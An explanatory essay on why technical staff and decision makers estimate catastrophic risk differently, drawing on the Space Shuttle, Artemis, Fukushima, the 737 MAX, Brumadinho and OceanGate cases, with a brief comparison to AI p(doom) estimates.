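# Why engineers and executives disagree about catastrophic risk inside the same organization

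## What are engineers and executives disagreeing about when they disagree about risk?

In organizations that build rockets, reactors or advanced AI systems, two groups judge danger. Technical staff, meaning engineers, researchers and inspectors, work directly on a system. Decision makers, meaning executives, program managers and directors, can stop, delay or approve a launch, a product or the training of a new AI model. Investigators of engineering disasters have often found that technical staff thought a catastrophe far more likely than decision makers did.

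The space shuttle is the best-known case. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. An agency flying twice a month would expect to lose a crew about every four years by the engineers' estimate and about every four thousand years by the managers'.

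Each of these figures is a risk estimate, a stated probability of a defined bad event over a defined exposure, here a single flight. The engineers' figure was also a dissenting estimate, meaning one that people inside an organization hold and that differs materially from the one its leaders act on.

A gap that wide sometimes reflects a disagreement over a fact, but people also quote different numbers because they have different events or periods of time in mind. Others agree on the number but disagree about whether to launch, either because they accept different amounts of risk or because they disagree about which side has the burden of proof. The distinction matters because more test data can narrow a dispute over a probability but not one over how much danger a Moon landing is worth.

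### Which event, and over how long

A cracked turbine blade, a lost engine, an abandoned mission and a dead crew are all failures, but they have very different probabilities. An engineer who works on one seal will naturally talk about the seal, while a program manager thinks about the whole vehicle. NASA sets separate limits for loss of mission and loss of crew, but in conversation people easily confuse different kinds of failure.

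Engineers and executives can also seem to disagree because they are considering different numbers of flights. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss passes one half on the 69th flight. So an engineer who warns that the program will probably lose a crew one day and a manager who calls tomorrow's flight 99% safe may have the same estimate of the risk per flight.

The problem is worse for artificial intelligence, where people quote their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One person may count only extinction this century. Another may include a permanent loss of human control, with no end date, or may assume that companies first succeed in building AI far more capable than people. Two employees of the same company could therefore disagree deeply while both saying 10%, or say 5% and 20% only because they are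 forecasting different things.

### How much risk is acceptable

Risk tolerance is the highest probability of an event that someone is willing to accept for the expected benefit. For example, the loss-of-crew threshold for the first two planned Moon landings in NASA's Artemis program is about 1 in 30 for the whole mission, from launch to splashdown, and about 1 in 40 for the operations at the Moon, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*, an account of a March 2026 audit. If the risks of each phase can be added together, that leaves about 1 in 120 for the launch, the journey and the return.

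The 1 in 30 figure is a decision rather than a measurement. NASA's Administrator approves such thresholds, which *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) defines as the level of risk that requires notifying the Administrator. The Administrator could change the figure to 1 in 50 without making the lander any safer.

For comparison, Spaceflight Now gives odds of 1 in 10 for Apollo crews and an actual risk of 1 in 70 for shuttle crews. These figures and the Artemis threshold measure different things. The shuttle figure is the number of losses divided by the number of flights. The Apollo figure can only be an estimate, since no Apollo crew died in flight. The Artemis threshold is the risk officials are willing to accept.

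Definitions of a safety threshold differ on what it commits a program to. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the maximum tolerable risk for a new design, which NASA pairs with a stricter long-term goal that the program should reach as it gains experience. Besides meeting the threshold, a system should be as safe as reasonably practicable, so failing to make a cheap improvement counts against it however low its overall risk. Under Bayt's later definition, a program that crosses the threshold has to tell the Administrator, but the definition does not itself forbid the flight.

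Estimates and tolerances also influence each other. Bayt instructs programs to base their loss-of-crew requirements on an analysis of what they can achieve, typically using the history of similar systems and sometimes adding margin for later changes. A limit set this way partly reflects what engineers think they can build. An executive who calls a 1 in 30 risk acceptable may think the benefit justifies it, or may accept it because nobody knew how to do better.

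The audit also offers a fairly clear example of a dispute over how much risk to tolerate. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* found gaps in the testing of the landers and noted that NASA would have no way to rescue a stranded crew. One gap is that the uncrewed demonstration flights do not have to carry life-support equipment. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that agency officials told the auditors this was "a careful choice based on risk, cost, and schedule". Both sides knew what the test flights would leave out, but they disagreed about whether the savings justified leaving it out. An agreed threshold has not ended the argument about whether to fly, either. In October 2026 NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was preparing to recommend that the agency re-examine its plans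 for Artemis IV, the first planned landing, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

### Who has to prove what

Suppose an engineer and a manager agree that a risk above 1 in 100 is too high, and that the evidence is compatible with a risk anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000. They can still reach opposite decisions if one would launch unless someone shows the vehicle to be unsafe and the other would wait until someone shows it to be safe.

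On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold because low temperatures might make the rubber rings slower to seal the booster joints. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that participants in a conference call that evening asked him to quantify his concern, and that he had no data with which to do it. He felt that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when flight readiness reviews usually required proof that it was safe.

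Feynman's questions brought out how hard it was to prove that the seal would fail, as Boisjoly had been trying to do. On launch day, five of the seals held, so no one could have proved that they would all fail. The engineers had reason to think failure was more likely than usual, and a warning of that kind cannot meet a demand for certainty even when it is right.

A clearer case of the same thing occurred in 2003, after insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers assessing the strike wanted photographs of the shuttle in orbit. According to *Columbia Case History*, a teaching document from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, they first had to prove that the flight was in danger, without the images that could have confirmed or refuted it.

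### Why experience rarely settles it

In the remaining cases, two people mean the same event over the same exposure but disagree about its probability. Evidence from the flights settles the disagreement, but it accumulates very slowly until something goes wrong.

Before the first flight, a person who considers only the two shuttle figures might think them equally likely. If the true risk is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row is 0.99^24, or 0.79. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, the chance is almost 1. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each figure according to how likely the 24 successes would be if that figure were true. After those flights, the probability of the engineers' figure falls from 50% to 0.79 / (0.79 + 1.00), or 44%.

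Then the 25th flight fails, as the shuttle's 25th did. A failure is 1,000 times more likely if the risk is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000. Before the failure, the odds were 0.79 to 1, slightly against the engineers' estimate. They are now nearly 800 to 1 in its favor.

| Record so far | Chance of that record if the risk is 1 in 100 | Probability now given to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No flights | – | 50% |
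| 24 successes | 79% | 44% |
| 100 successes | 37% | 27% |
| 300 successes | 5% | 5% |
| 24 successes, then a failure | 0.8% | 99.9% |

The fourth row follows a common statistical convention, in which researchers reject a hypothesis "at the 95% level" if a result at least as unfavorable to it would occur less than 5% of the time were it true. Rejecting a risk of 1 in 100 by this standard takes about 300 straight successes, more than twice the 135 flights the shuttle made in thirty years. The number needed grows in proportion as the risk shrinks, so showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 takes some 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than eight centuries of daily launches. Feynman argued in his appendix that if the probability really were that small, a feasible number of flights would produce only a string of successes, which could not give a precise figure.

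Before the Challenger launch, the shuttle had flown 24 successful missions. By the same 95% standard, that record ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight, so it could not show whether the shuttle met a limit of 1 in 100. The burden of proof matters so much in practice because whichever side had to prove its case from that record would lose.

A single safe return provides even less information. Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and back, and NASA (2026) reported that its heat shield performed as expected. Someone who had put the risk of losing that crew at 1 in 30 would still have given them a 29 in 30 chance of returning safely.

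The worked example overstates in some ways how much people can learn from experience. It starts from even odds, but a manager who began 99 to 1 in favor of the lower figure would favor the higher one by only about 8 to 1 after the failure, and a manager who began with enough confidence would attribute the accident to bad luck. It also considers only two possible risks. One loss in 25 flights is strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000 but barely distinguishes 1 in 100 from 1 in 50. Finally, it assumes that every flight carries the same risk, although engineers modify the hardware and the weather changes, so people can always argue about which earlier flights count.

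Near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, ought to help people judge risk because they are more frequent than disasters. Feynman argued that a vehicle with a substantial risk would show troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of flights. But people can interpret the same near miss differently. An engineer may see a scorched seal as a warning that the joint does not work as designed, while a manager may see a joint that took some damage and held. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes of the 2003 loss of the shuttle.

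### Probabilities without a failure record

When failures are too rare to count, analysts have to estimate their probability by listing accident scenarios, giving each a probability and adding up the results. Dezfuli and colleagues call this a synthetic estimate, as opposed to an actuarial one, which rests on enough failure data. The usual synthetic method is probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure probabilities of parts and events into one for the whole system.

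A calculated risk omits any scenario nobody thought of and understates any that the analysts misjudged. Dezfuli and colleagues class both shuttle accidents as misjudged scenarios. They propose reserving part of the tolerable risk for what the calculation misses. This margin would initially be based on the history of similar systems and would shrink as flights accumulate. If NASA reserved half of a 1 in 30 limit, the calculated risk would have to be below 1 in 60. Bayt also warns that calculated values alone are not enough to determine that a system is safe.

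A p(doom) is based on much less evidence. There are no past AI-caused extinctions to count, no settled list of scenarios with a failure rate for each, and no family of similar systems from which to size a margin. When an employee or chief executive of a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) gives a number, it is a personal judgment based on theory, analogy and the behavior of present models. That judgment can still be meaningful, but it is hard to check. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can only be measured over many forecasts, so the most anyone can do is look at how the same person has done on other questions and assume that the skill carries over.

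Years without an AI catastrophe would be some evidence of safety, as the 24 flights were. But most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, so they consider a quiet year with weaker systems only slight evidence. A catastrophe would change the estimated odds by a factor of a thousand, but waiting for one is too dangerous.

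## How far apart were the estimates in the Space Shuttle program?

The shuttle estimates are easier to check than a p(doom) because the program has ended and its flight record is complete. The famous pair of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 simplifies them. Some figures are for a single booster, some for the main engines and some for the whole vehicle, and engineers disagreed with one another as well as with their managers.

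### Counting rocket failures

Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges that ground controllers could use to destroy it if it was falling toward a city. He found that solid-fuel rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25.

Feynman thought that rate was too high for the shuttle's boosters because it included the first few flights of new rockets, when engineers are still discovering design errors. He suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. Special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but he doubted anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The shuttle had two boosters, so a risk of 1 in 100 for each meant about 1 in 50 per flight.

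Feynman recalled in *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (1988) that Ullian settled on about 1 in 100, which he thought was high enough to justify the charges. Senior NASA officials told Ullian to leave the charges off. They put the probability of failure at 1 in 100,000 and said the shuttle would never fall on a city.

The officials objected that Ullian had counted rockets without crews. Because the shuttle carried people, NASA argued in one document, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. NASA added that crewed programs had a history of success and had come to rely on engineering judgment, while uncrewed programs used numerical probabilities. Feynman found this inconsistent because NASA dismissed the history of solid rockets but appealed to the history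 of crewed flight. He also asked why, if judgment was to replace statistics, the engineers' judgment differed so much from management's.

The adjustment from 1 in 25 to 1 in 100 already allowed for the extra care that, as NASA reasonably argued, builders take over a crewed vehicle. Reliability would have had to improve another thousandfold to match the officials' figure.

### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

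NASA planned to use the shuttle to launch Galileo, a planetary probe with a plutonium power supply. An accident during launch could scatter the plutonium, so the White House wanted a risk estimate before deciding whether the flight should proceed. The document that Feynman quoted was a set of data that NASA's Johnson Space Center issued for this purpose in February 1985.

NASA estimated the risk several times, according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The first study identified the boosters as the greatest danger and found that such rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA replaced that rate with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the analysts had gathered failure data and then disregarded them, "apparently per sponsor direction". A reading of the boosters' track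 record suggested about 1 in 100. Johnson Space Center's own safety analysis, which appears to be the one Feynman quoted, put the probability of the kind of booster failure that later destroyed Challenger at 1 in 100,000.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 probably began as an estimate for the boosters, but managers also gave it for the main engines and for the whole vehicle. It cannot have been right for all three, because if the boosters and the engines each destroyed one shuttle in 100,000 flights, the vehicle's risk would already be about 2 in 100,000, without counting the heat shield or the landing. The repeated figure suggests that managers were quoting a standard and had not calculated anything.

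At a House hearing in March 1986, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, called one failure in 100,000 uses a "design objective" for the shuttle's boosters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. A design objective describes how safe a booster should be, so it is closer to a risk tolerance than to a risk estimate. But Silveira also testified that NASA had built the boosters to that level, which is a claim about how safe they actually were.

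The same hearing revealed a dispute between NASA and the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, whose members came from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon. The panel had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, based on 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. The Los Angeles Times reported that the panel's chairmen had raised the difference with NASA several times but could not "stretch" the historical data far enough to match the agency's figure. The two sides were apparently still trying to resolve the dispute when Challenger flew.

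Silveira replied that the panel had ignored advances in rocket design and the extra margins in crewed vehicles. He said NASA had tried similar estimates for Apollo and had thrown the study away because the results were so pessimistic. Jones reports that one Apollo analysis put the chance of success below 5% and that NASA's Administrator feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon without losing anyone in flight, so officials had some reason to distrust this kind of calculation. But although their experience showed that a risk estimate could be much too high, it gave them no reason to believe one as low as 1 in 100,000.

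### Disagreement among the engineers

Feynman collected four estimates for the shuttle's three liquid-fueled main engines, and they do not divide neatly between engineers and managers.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure due to the main engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
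| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Management gave the lowest estimate of the risk. The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers, who made the engine, was 10 times higher, but it was still closer to management's than to that of the engineers at Marshall. Compared with Rocketdyne's estimate, Marshall's was about 33 times higher and the consultant's at least 100 times higher. Someone who had asked only Rocketdyne's engineers would have heard a reassuring number and found a fairly modest gap between technical staff and decision makers.

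Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' operating record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, which suggested that engineers were fixing the problems. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, which gave a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

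Having three engines less than tripled that risk, because the shuttle could abort a launch on two engines and some failures would stay confined to one. Feynman therefore estimated a risk of at least 1 in 500 per mission from unknown problems alone, and would add the risk from known problems that engineers had not yet solved. The estimates from Marshall and the consultant are compatible with this minimum, while Rocketdyne's is one-twentieth of it. A manufacturer has commercial reasons to believe in its engine, though nothing in the record shows that such reasons influenced Rocketdyne's engineers.

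There was little sign of a gap in the shuttle's flight software work. A separate group tested the software as a customer would and took any error very seriously. It had found unexpected errors only about six times. Feynman recalled that engineers and managers in this area communicated well and did not relax their criteria. But he noted in his appendix that managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because, they said, the tests were expensive and no longer necessary.

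### The "safety factor of three"

Officials also drew confidence from the damaged seals. Hot gas had eroded the boosters' rubber O-rings on several flights, and on one of them the erosion reached one-third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that the seals had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman thought NASA officials had misunderstood the term "safety factor," and used a bridge to explain why. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Similarly, the O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant that their design had failed.

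The supposed margin would have helped only if NASA could be confident that the next erosion would not be three times deeper. NASA predicted the depth with a mathematical model, but its central formula was a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points were twice the curve's value, so for that reason alone, erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. The strength of the gas jet also depended on holes in the joint's putty, which nobody could predict. Gas had leaked past rings that were not eroded all the way through, so a seal could fail before erosion reached the depth in the experiment.

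The rules for the main engines changed in a similar way. NASA first required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time being certified, and later applied this rule to separate components. Inspectors then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for all such blades. It defended this limit by pointing out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that, 1,900 seconds, was above the limit.

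Feynman pointed out that two other turbines had run at least that long and had 17 cracked blades between them. The new limit also abandoned the factor of two, since it allowed blades to run up to the point at which inspectors had seen one crack. Finally, NASA counted only a complete fracture as a failure, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, counted a crack. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspections between flights to catch them, and that a new blade design seemed to have stopped the cracking. But he objected that officials kept adjusting the standard to fit what the engine could do.

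Such adjustments help explain how a manager could read many damage reports and still believe the risk was very low. Feynman also suspected that NASA wanted to assure the government of its perfection to protect its funding. He estimated the whole vehicle's chance of failure to be "of the order of a percent", though he said it was difficult to be more accurate.

### Who was closer?

The program's complete record strongly supports the engineers' estimates. It lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If every flight had carried a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been 39%. At a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, that chance would have been about one in a million.

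That comparison may make the engineers look more accurate than they were. NASA made the shuttle safer after each accident, so an average over thirty years understates the danger of the early flights. As the program was ending, NASA analysts estimated how the risk had changed. *Shuttle Risk Progression by Flight* explains that they used the risk model and knowledge they had by then to calculate the risk of the early vehicle.

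Each of the first nine flights had a 1 in 9 chance of ending in catastrophe, and each of the next 16, including Challenger's last, had a 1 in 10 chance, according to a newspaper report quoted by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. By the end of the program the risk had fallen to 1 in 90. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces a chart from the same analysis that gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. By either figure, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was roughly ten times too low for the vehicle they were working on, and the managers' estimate was about ten thousand times too low.

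The shuttle's risk fell in steps after accidents had made its main sources obvious, rather than steadily with practice. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with those sources. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger reduced the total risk by about 40%, which would bring a risk of 1 in 10 down to about 1 in 17. A later change in how NASA applied the foam insulation raised it again by about 80%, because more debris struck the shuttle.

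The retrospective figures also warrant caution. If they are correct, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was (8/9)^9 × (9/10)^15, or about 7%. Using 1 in 12 for the first nine flights raises this only to 9%. Either NASA was lucky until January 1986 or the model overstates the early risk.

Luck is a reasonable explanation, since a 7% chance is not very remote. The retrospective figures imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but a program with those risks would still have one loss or none about a quarter of the time. The flight record also does not show whether the model or the engineers were right, because 24 successes followed by a loss are almost as likely under the retrospective figures (0.7%) as at a risk of 1 in 100 (0.8%). The case that the engineers were too optimistic therefore depends on the model.

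The model could overestimate the risk because its builders knew which accidents had happened. A rare failure that happens to occur early looks common in hindsight. Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate what a detailed assessment would have shown without knowledge from the two accidents. For Challenger's last flight, they arrived at roughly 1 in 50, about one-fifth of the retrospective risk. At that level, NASA would have had a 62% chance of completing 24 flights safely. But such an assessment would have understated the two dangers that later killed the crews, so 1 in 50 is probably too low, and the true risk may lie between it and 1 in 10.

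NASA could not have known the exact risk of a shuttle flight, but people had given it estimates of about the right size. John Shannon, the shuttle program manager in 2011, said that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. If each of the two boosters failed once in 100 flights, and the engines failed on 1 or 2 flights in 100, as the consultant estimated, the total risk was 3% or 4% before counting other dangers. Benjamin and colleagues list earlier predictions that include one analysis giving 1 in 35 and another giving between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. NASA had assumed that same lower range for the boosters after setting aside their failure record.

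Formal risk assessments remained too optimistic even after Challenger. Williams, Ross and Nieberding report in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that assessments from a dozen years into the program gave failure probabilities many times lower than retrospective ones. They attribute much of the difference to analysts who considered the reliability of components but left out human error. Cross and Vesely give a more general reason in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. New rockets fail far more often in their early flights than risk assessments predict, because the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and experience have removed many of the faults. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 fits this pattern. It was close to the 1 in 90 that NASA calculated for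 the shuttle at the end of its career, after thirty years of flights and the changes that followed two accidents.

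## Did engineers' warnings reach the top in other engineering failures?

At NASA, some of the engineers' estimates reached senior officials, who rejected them, while others came to light only because Feynman asked. Both happened again in later failures at a Japanese nuclear plant, an aircraft manufacturer, a Brazilian mine, a submersible company and NASA itself. These cases show whether staff had a numerical estimate of the risk or only a concern, how far up the warning went and how the person who received it responded. Investigators studied them because they ended in disaster or came close, so we can't use them to judge how often engineers' warnings are right.

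### A wave height at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. In 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast and cause a large tsunami. This included the stretch facing Fukushima, which had no record of such an earthquake. The body estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

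In March 2008, engineers at a TEPCO subsidiary took a model of an 1896 earthquake farther north, moved it to the waters off Fukushima, and calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the southern end of TEPCO's nuclear plant there. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground only 10 meters above sea level, and TEPCO had designed its defenses for a tsunami of about 6 meters.

The engineers had therefore estimated how high the water would come if that earthquake happened, but not how likely the earthquake was. Turning that height into a risk estimate meant relying on the government body's odds, which TEPCO's leaders doubted.

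In June 2008, staff presented the calculation to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. They met him again on July 31 to discuss countermeasures, including a seawall that would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. Muto decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the earthquake question further, and to keep using the society's existing method in the meantime. One of the engineers later testified that the strength went out of him when he heard the decision.

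A rougher estimate went higher in the company in February 2009, when a senior manager said at a meeting with the chairman that some people were talking about a tsunami of around 14 meters. TEPCO gave the 15.7-meter figure to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the area around the four reactors to a depth of several meters, and three reactors melted down.

Even if the executives accepted the government body's figure, they may have thought that delay carried little risk. A 6% chance in 30 years is about 0.2% a year, or 0.6% over three years of further study. Whether or not they reasoned this way, it is easy to postpone a decision about a disaster that is unlikely in any given year, because almost any single postponement passes without one.

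Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. In a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. It considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require a response and thought that making key buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen such a tsunami from the information they had. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive on criminal charges of professional negligence. The lower courts in that case had focused on whether the executives had a duty to shut the plant down, and found the evidence too weak to impose one.

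These rulings settle only who is legally liable, not whether Muto's decision was wise. A warning has to be very reliable before it obliges anyone to close a power station, but much weaker evidence could justify moving a backup generator uphill.

The engineers' calculation also matched the 2011 disaster less closely than it seems to. The earthquake had a magnitude of 9, far larger than the one they had modeled, and water came over the plant's eastern side as well as the south. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court found that a seawall designed from the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept the water out. A wall that took four years to build would also not have been ready by March 2011. The engineers were right that the sea could flood the site, but acting on their warning would have prevented the meltdowns only if TEPCO had also chosen protections that were quicker to put in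 place than the wall.

### Fifteen more crashes

In the Boeing case, staff at the regulator produced a forecast of deaths. On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

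Within weeks, staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a change to MCAS the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling such a failure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later. The House Transportation Committee's report on its 18-month investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), discusses the estimate under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety".

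The estimate of fifteen crashes covered several decades and thousands of planes that Boeing had not yet built. If the fleet eventually consisted of 4,800 aircraft, each flying for 30 years, fifteen crashes would amount to an average of one per 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time of the second crash, so the estimate implied a less than 2% chance of losing another aircraft in the four and a half months after the first crash. An official who believed the estimate could have thought the fleet safe enough to fly until the new software was ready, even though fifteen crashes sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground it.

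The second crash therefore suggests that the estimate was much too low, even though it was alarming enough to make headlines when the committee disclosed it. Bad luck could also explain the second crash, but the first had come only 17 months after the aircraft entered service. The committee's staff attributed both crashes partly to faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and any forecast that relied on similar assumptions would have understated the danger. As with the shuttle, the technical staff's estimate was too low, but it was closer to the truth than the level of risk their superiors' actions implied.

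Before the crashes, people at Boeing had worries but no fleet-wide estimate of the risk, and some of what they knew never reached the program's chief project engineer. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation of the software and judged the result "catastrophic". In 2015 an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the kind of failure that later activated it on both flights. The House Transportation Committee found that the chief project engineer had approved the software without fully understanding it. He told investigators he had not known about the test pilot's result or that the software relied on one sensor.

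Other warnings did reach executives. In June 2018 a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 program that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane. He urged the company to halt production so that exhausted workers could catch up, but Boeing kept the line running. He was worried about assembly quality, not the software that pushed both aircraft into the ground, so Boeing could have followed his advice without finding the flaw.

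The FAA delegates some of its work checking that designs meet the rules to Boeing employees. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. This suggests that an employee who disagreed with the company's estimate of the risk from MCAS would have hesitated to report it, though the survey doesn't show that any of them disagreed.

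The regulator had a similar problem. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). One dispute, unrelated to either crash, was over how well the design protected the rudder cables from fragments of a broken engine.

The committee also blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, so the case is not simply one of managers ignoring engineers who knew. Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee agreed that it probably had, and took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

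### Twice the limit at Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed above a canteen and offices at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in Minas Gerais, Brazil. The mud killed about 270 people, many of them employees of the mine's owner, Vale.

In this case, staff had a risk estimate and a written limit to compare it with. Reuters reported in February 2019 that an internal Vale document from October 2018 had put the dam's chance of failing at 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the maximum of 1 in 10,000 in the company's guidelines. The document placed the dam and nine others in an "attention zone". Vale replied that this category did not mean a collapse was imminent, and that it knew of no report warning of one.

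Vale's reply is easier to understand given how small the estimated risk was. Ten dams that each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing each year would produce one collapse in about 500 years. A manager reading the document would have seen a breach of policy that called for a repair program, but probably not a reason to empty the canteen that week. The dam collapsed less than four months later, so the true risk was probably many times higher. If so, the document was right that the risk exceeded the limit, but its estimate of double the limit was far too low.

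Other calculations gave stronger grounds for alarm. Engineers at TÜV SÜD, the German inspection company Vale had hired to certify the dam, calculated how well it would resist liquefaction, in which wet, loosely packed waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. They got a safety factor of 1.09, meaning the dam was only 9% stronger than it needed to be to stand up. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3, but TÜV SÜD still certified the dam as stable twice in 2018. A panel of engineers that studied the collapse concluded that liquefaction had caused it and that the dam had shown no visible signs of distress beforehand, so the calculations were among the few possible warnings.

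How far up the company this information went is still disputed. In January 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide, including Vale's former chief executive, who denies wrongdoing. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in 2022 that Vale had improperly obtained stability certificates for the dam and misled investors about its safety. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. At a minimum, the people who managed the company's dam risks knew that this dam's risk exceeded the limit, and the canteen stayed open. The certificate also gave anyone above them a simpler, more reassuring document to read than the risk analysis.

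### The inspection of the Titan

A warning can also reach a company's top executives directly and still not prevent a disaster. OceanGate, a small American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down, in a submersible called the Titan. The vessel imploded on June 18, 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

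David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the Titan in January 2018. He told the U.S. Coast Guard that Rush had requested the inspection, Good Morning America reported. Lochridge's findings, in OceanGate's inspection report (2018), list defects and missing evidence but give no probability of failure. He wanted to see the viewport's pressure test results, which the engineering director had refused to produce. According to WMEX, a Boston radio station, Lochridge wrote that colleagues had dismissed his concerns several times and that he now wanted an official record. He recommended that nobody be aboard during the upcoming trials.

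Rush met Lochridge the next day. In a recording of the meeting, Rush says that the company had hired Lochridge for his attention to safety, but that his idea of the correct way to proceed was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge shortly afterward. He filed a whistleblower complaint with the federal workplace safety agency in February, and the company sued him, accusing him of violating a confidentiality agreement, as CBS News reported.

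Coast Guard investigators concluded in 2025 that this dismissal taught the remaining senior staff to keep opposing views to themselves. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* quotes their finding that Rush had deliberately sidelined the board of directors and mostly used its meetings to tell members what he planned to do. He was in effect the chief executive, the safety officer and the main pilot, so employees who disagreed with him had nobody above him to go to.

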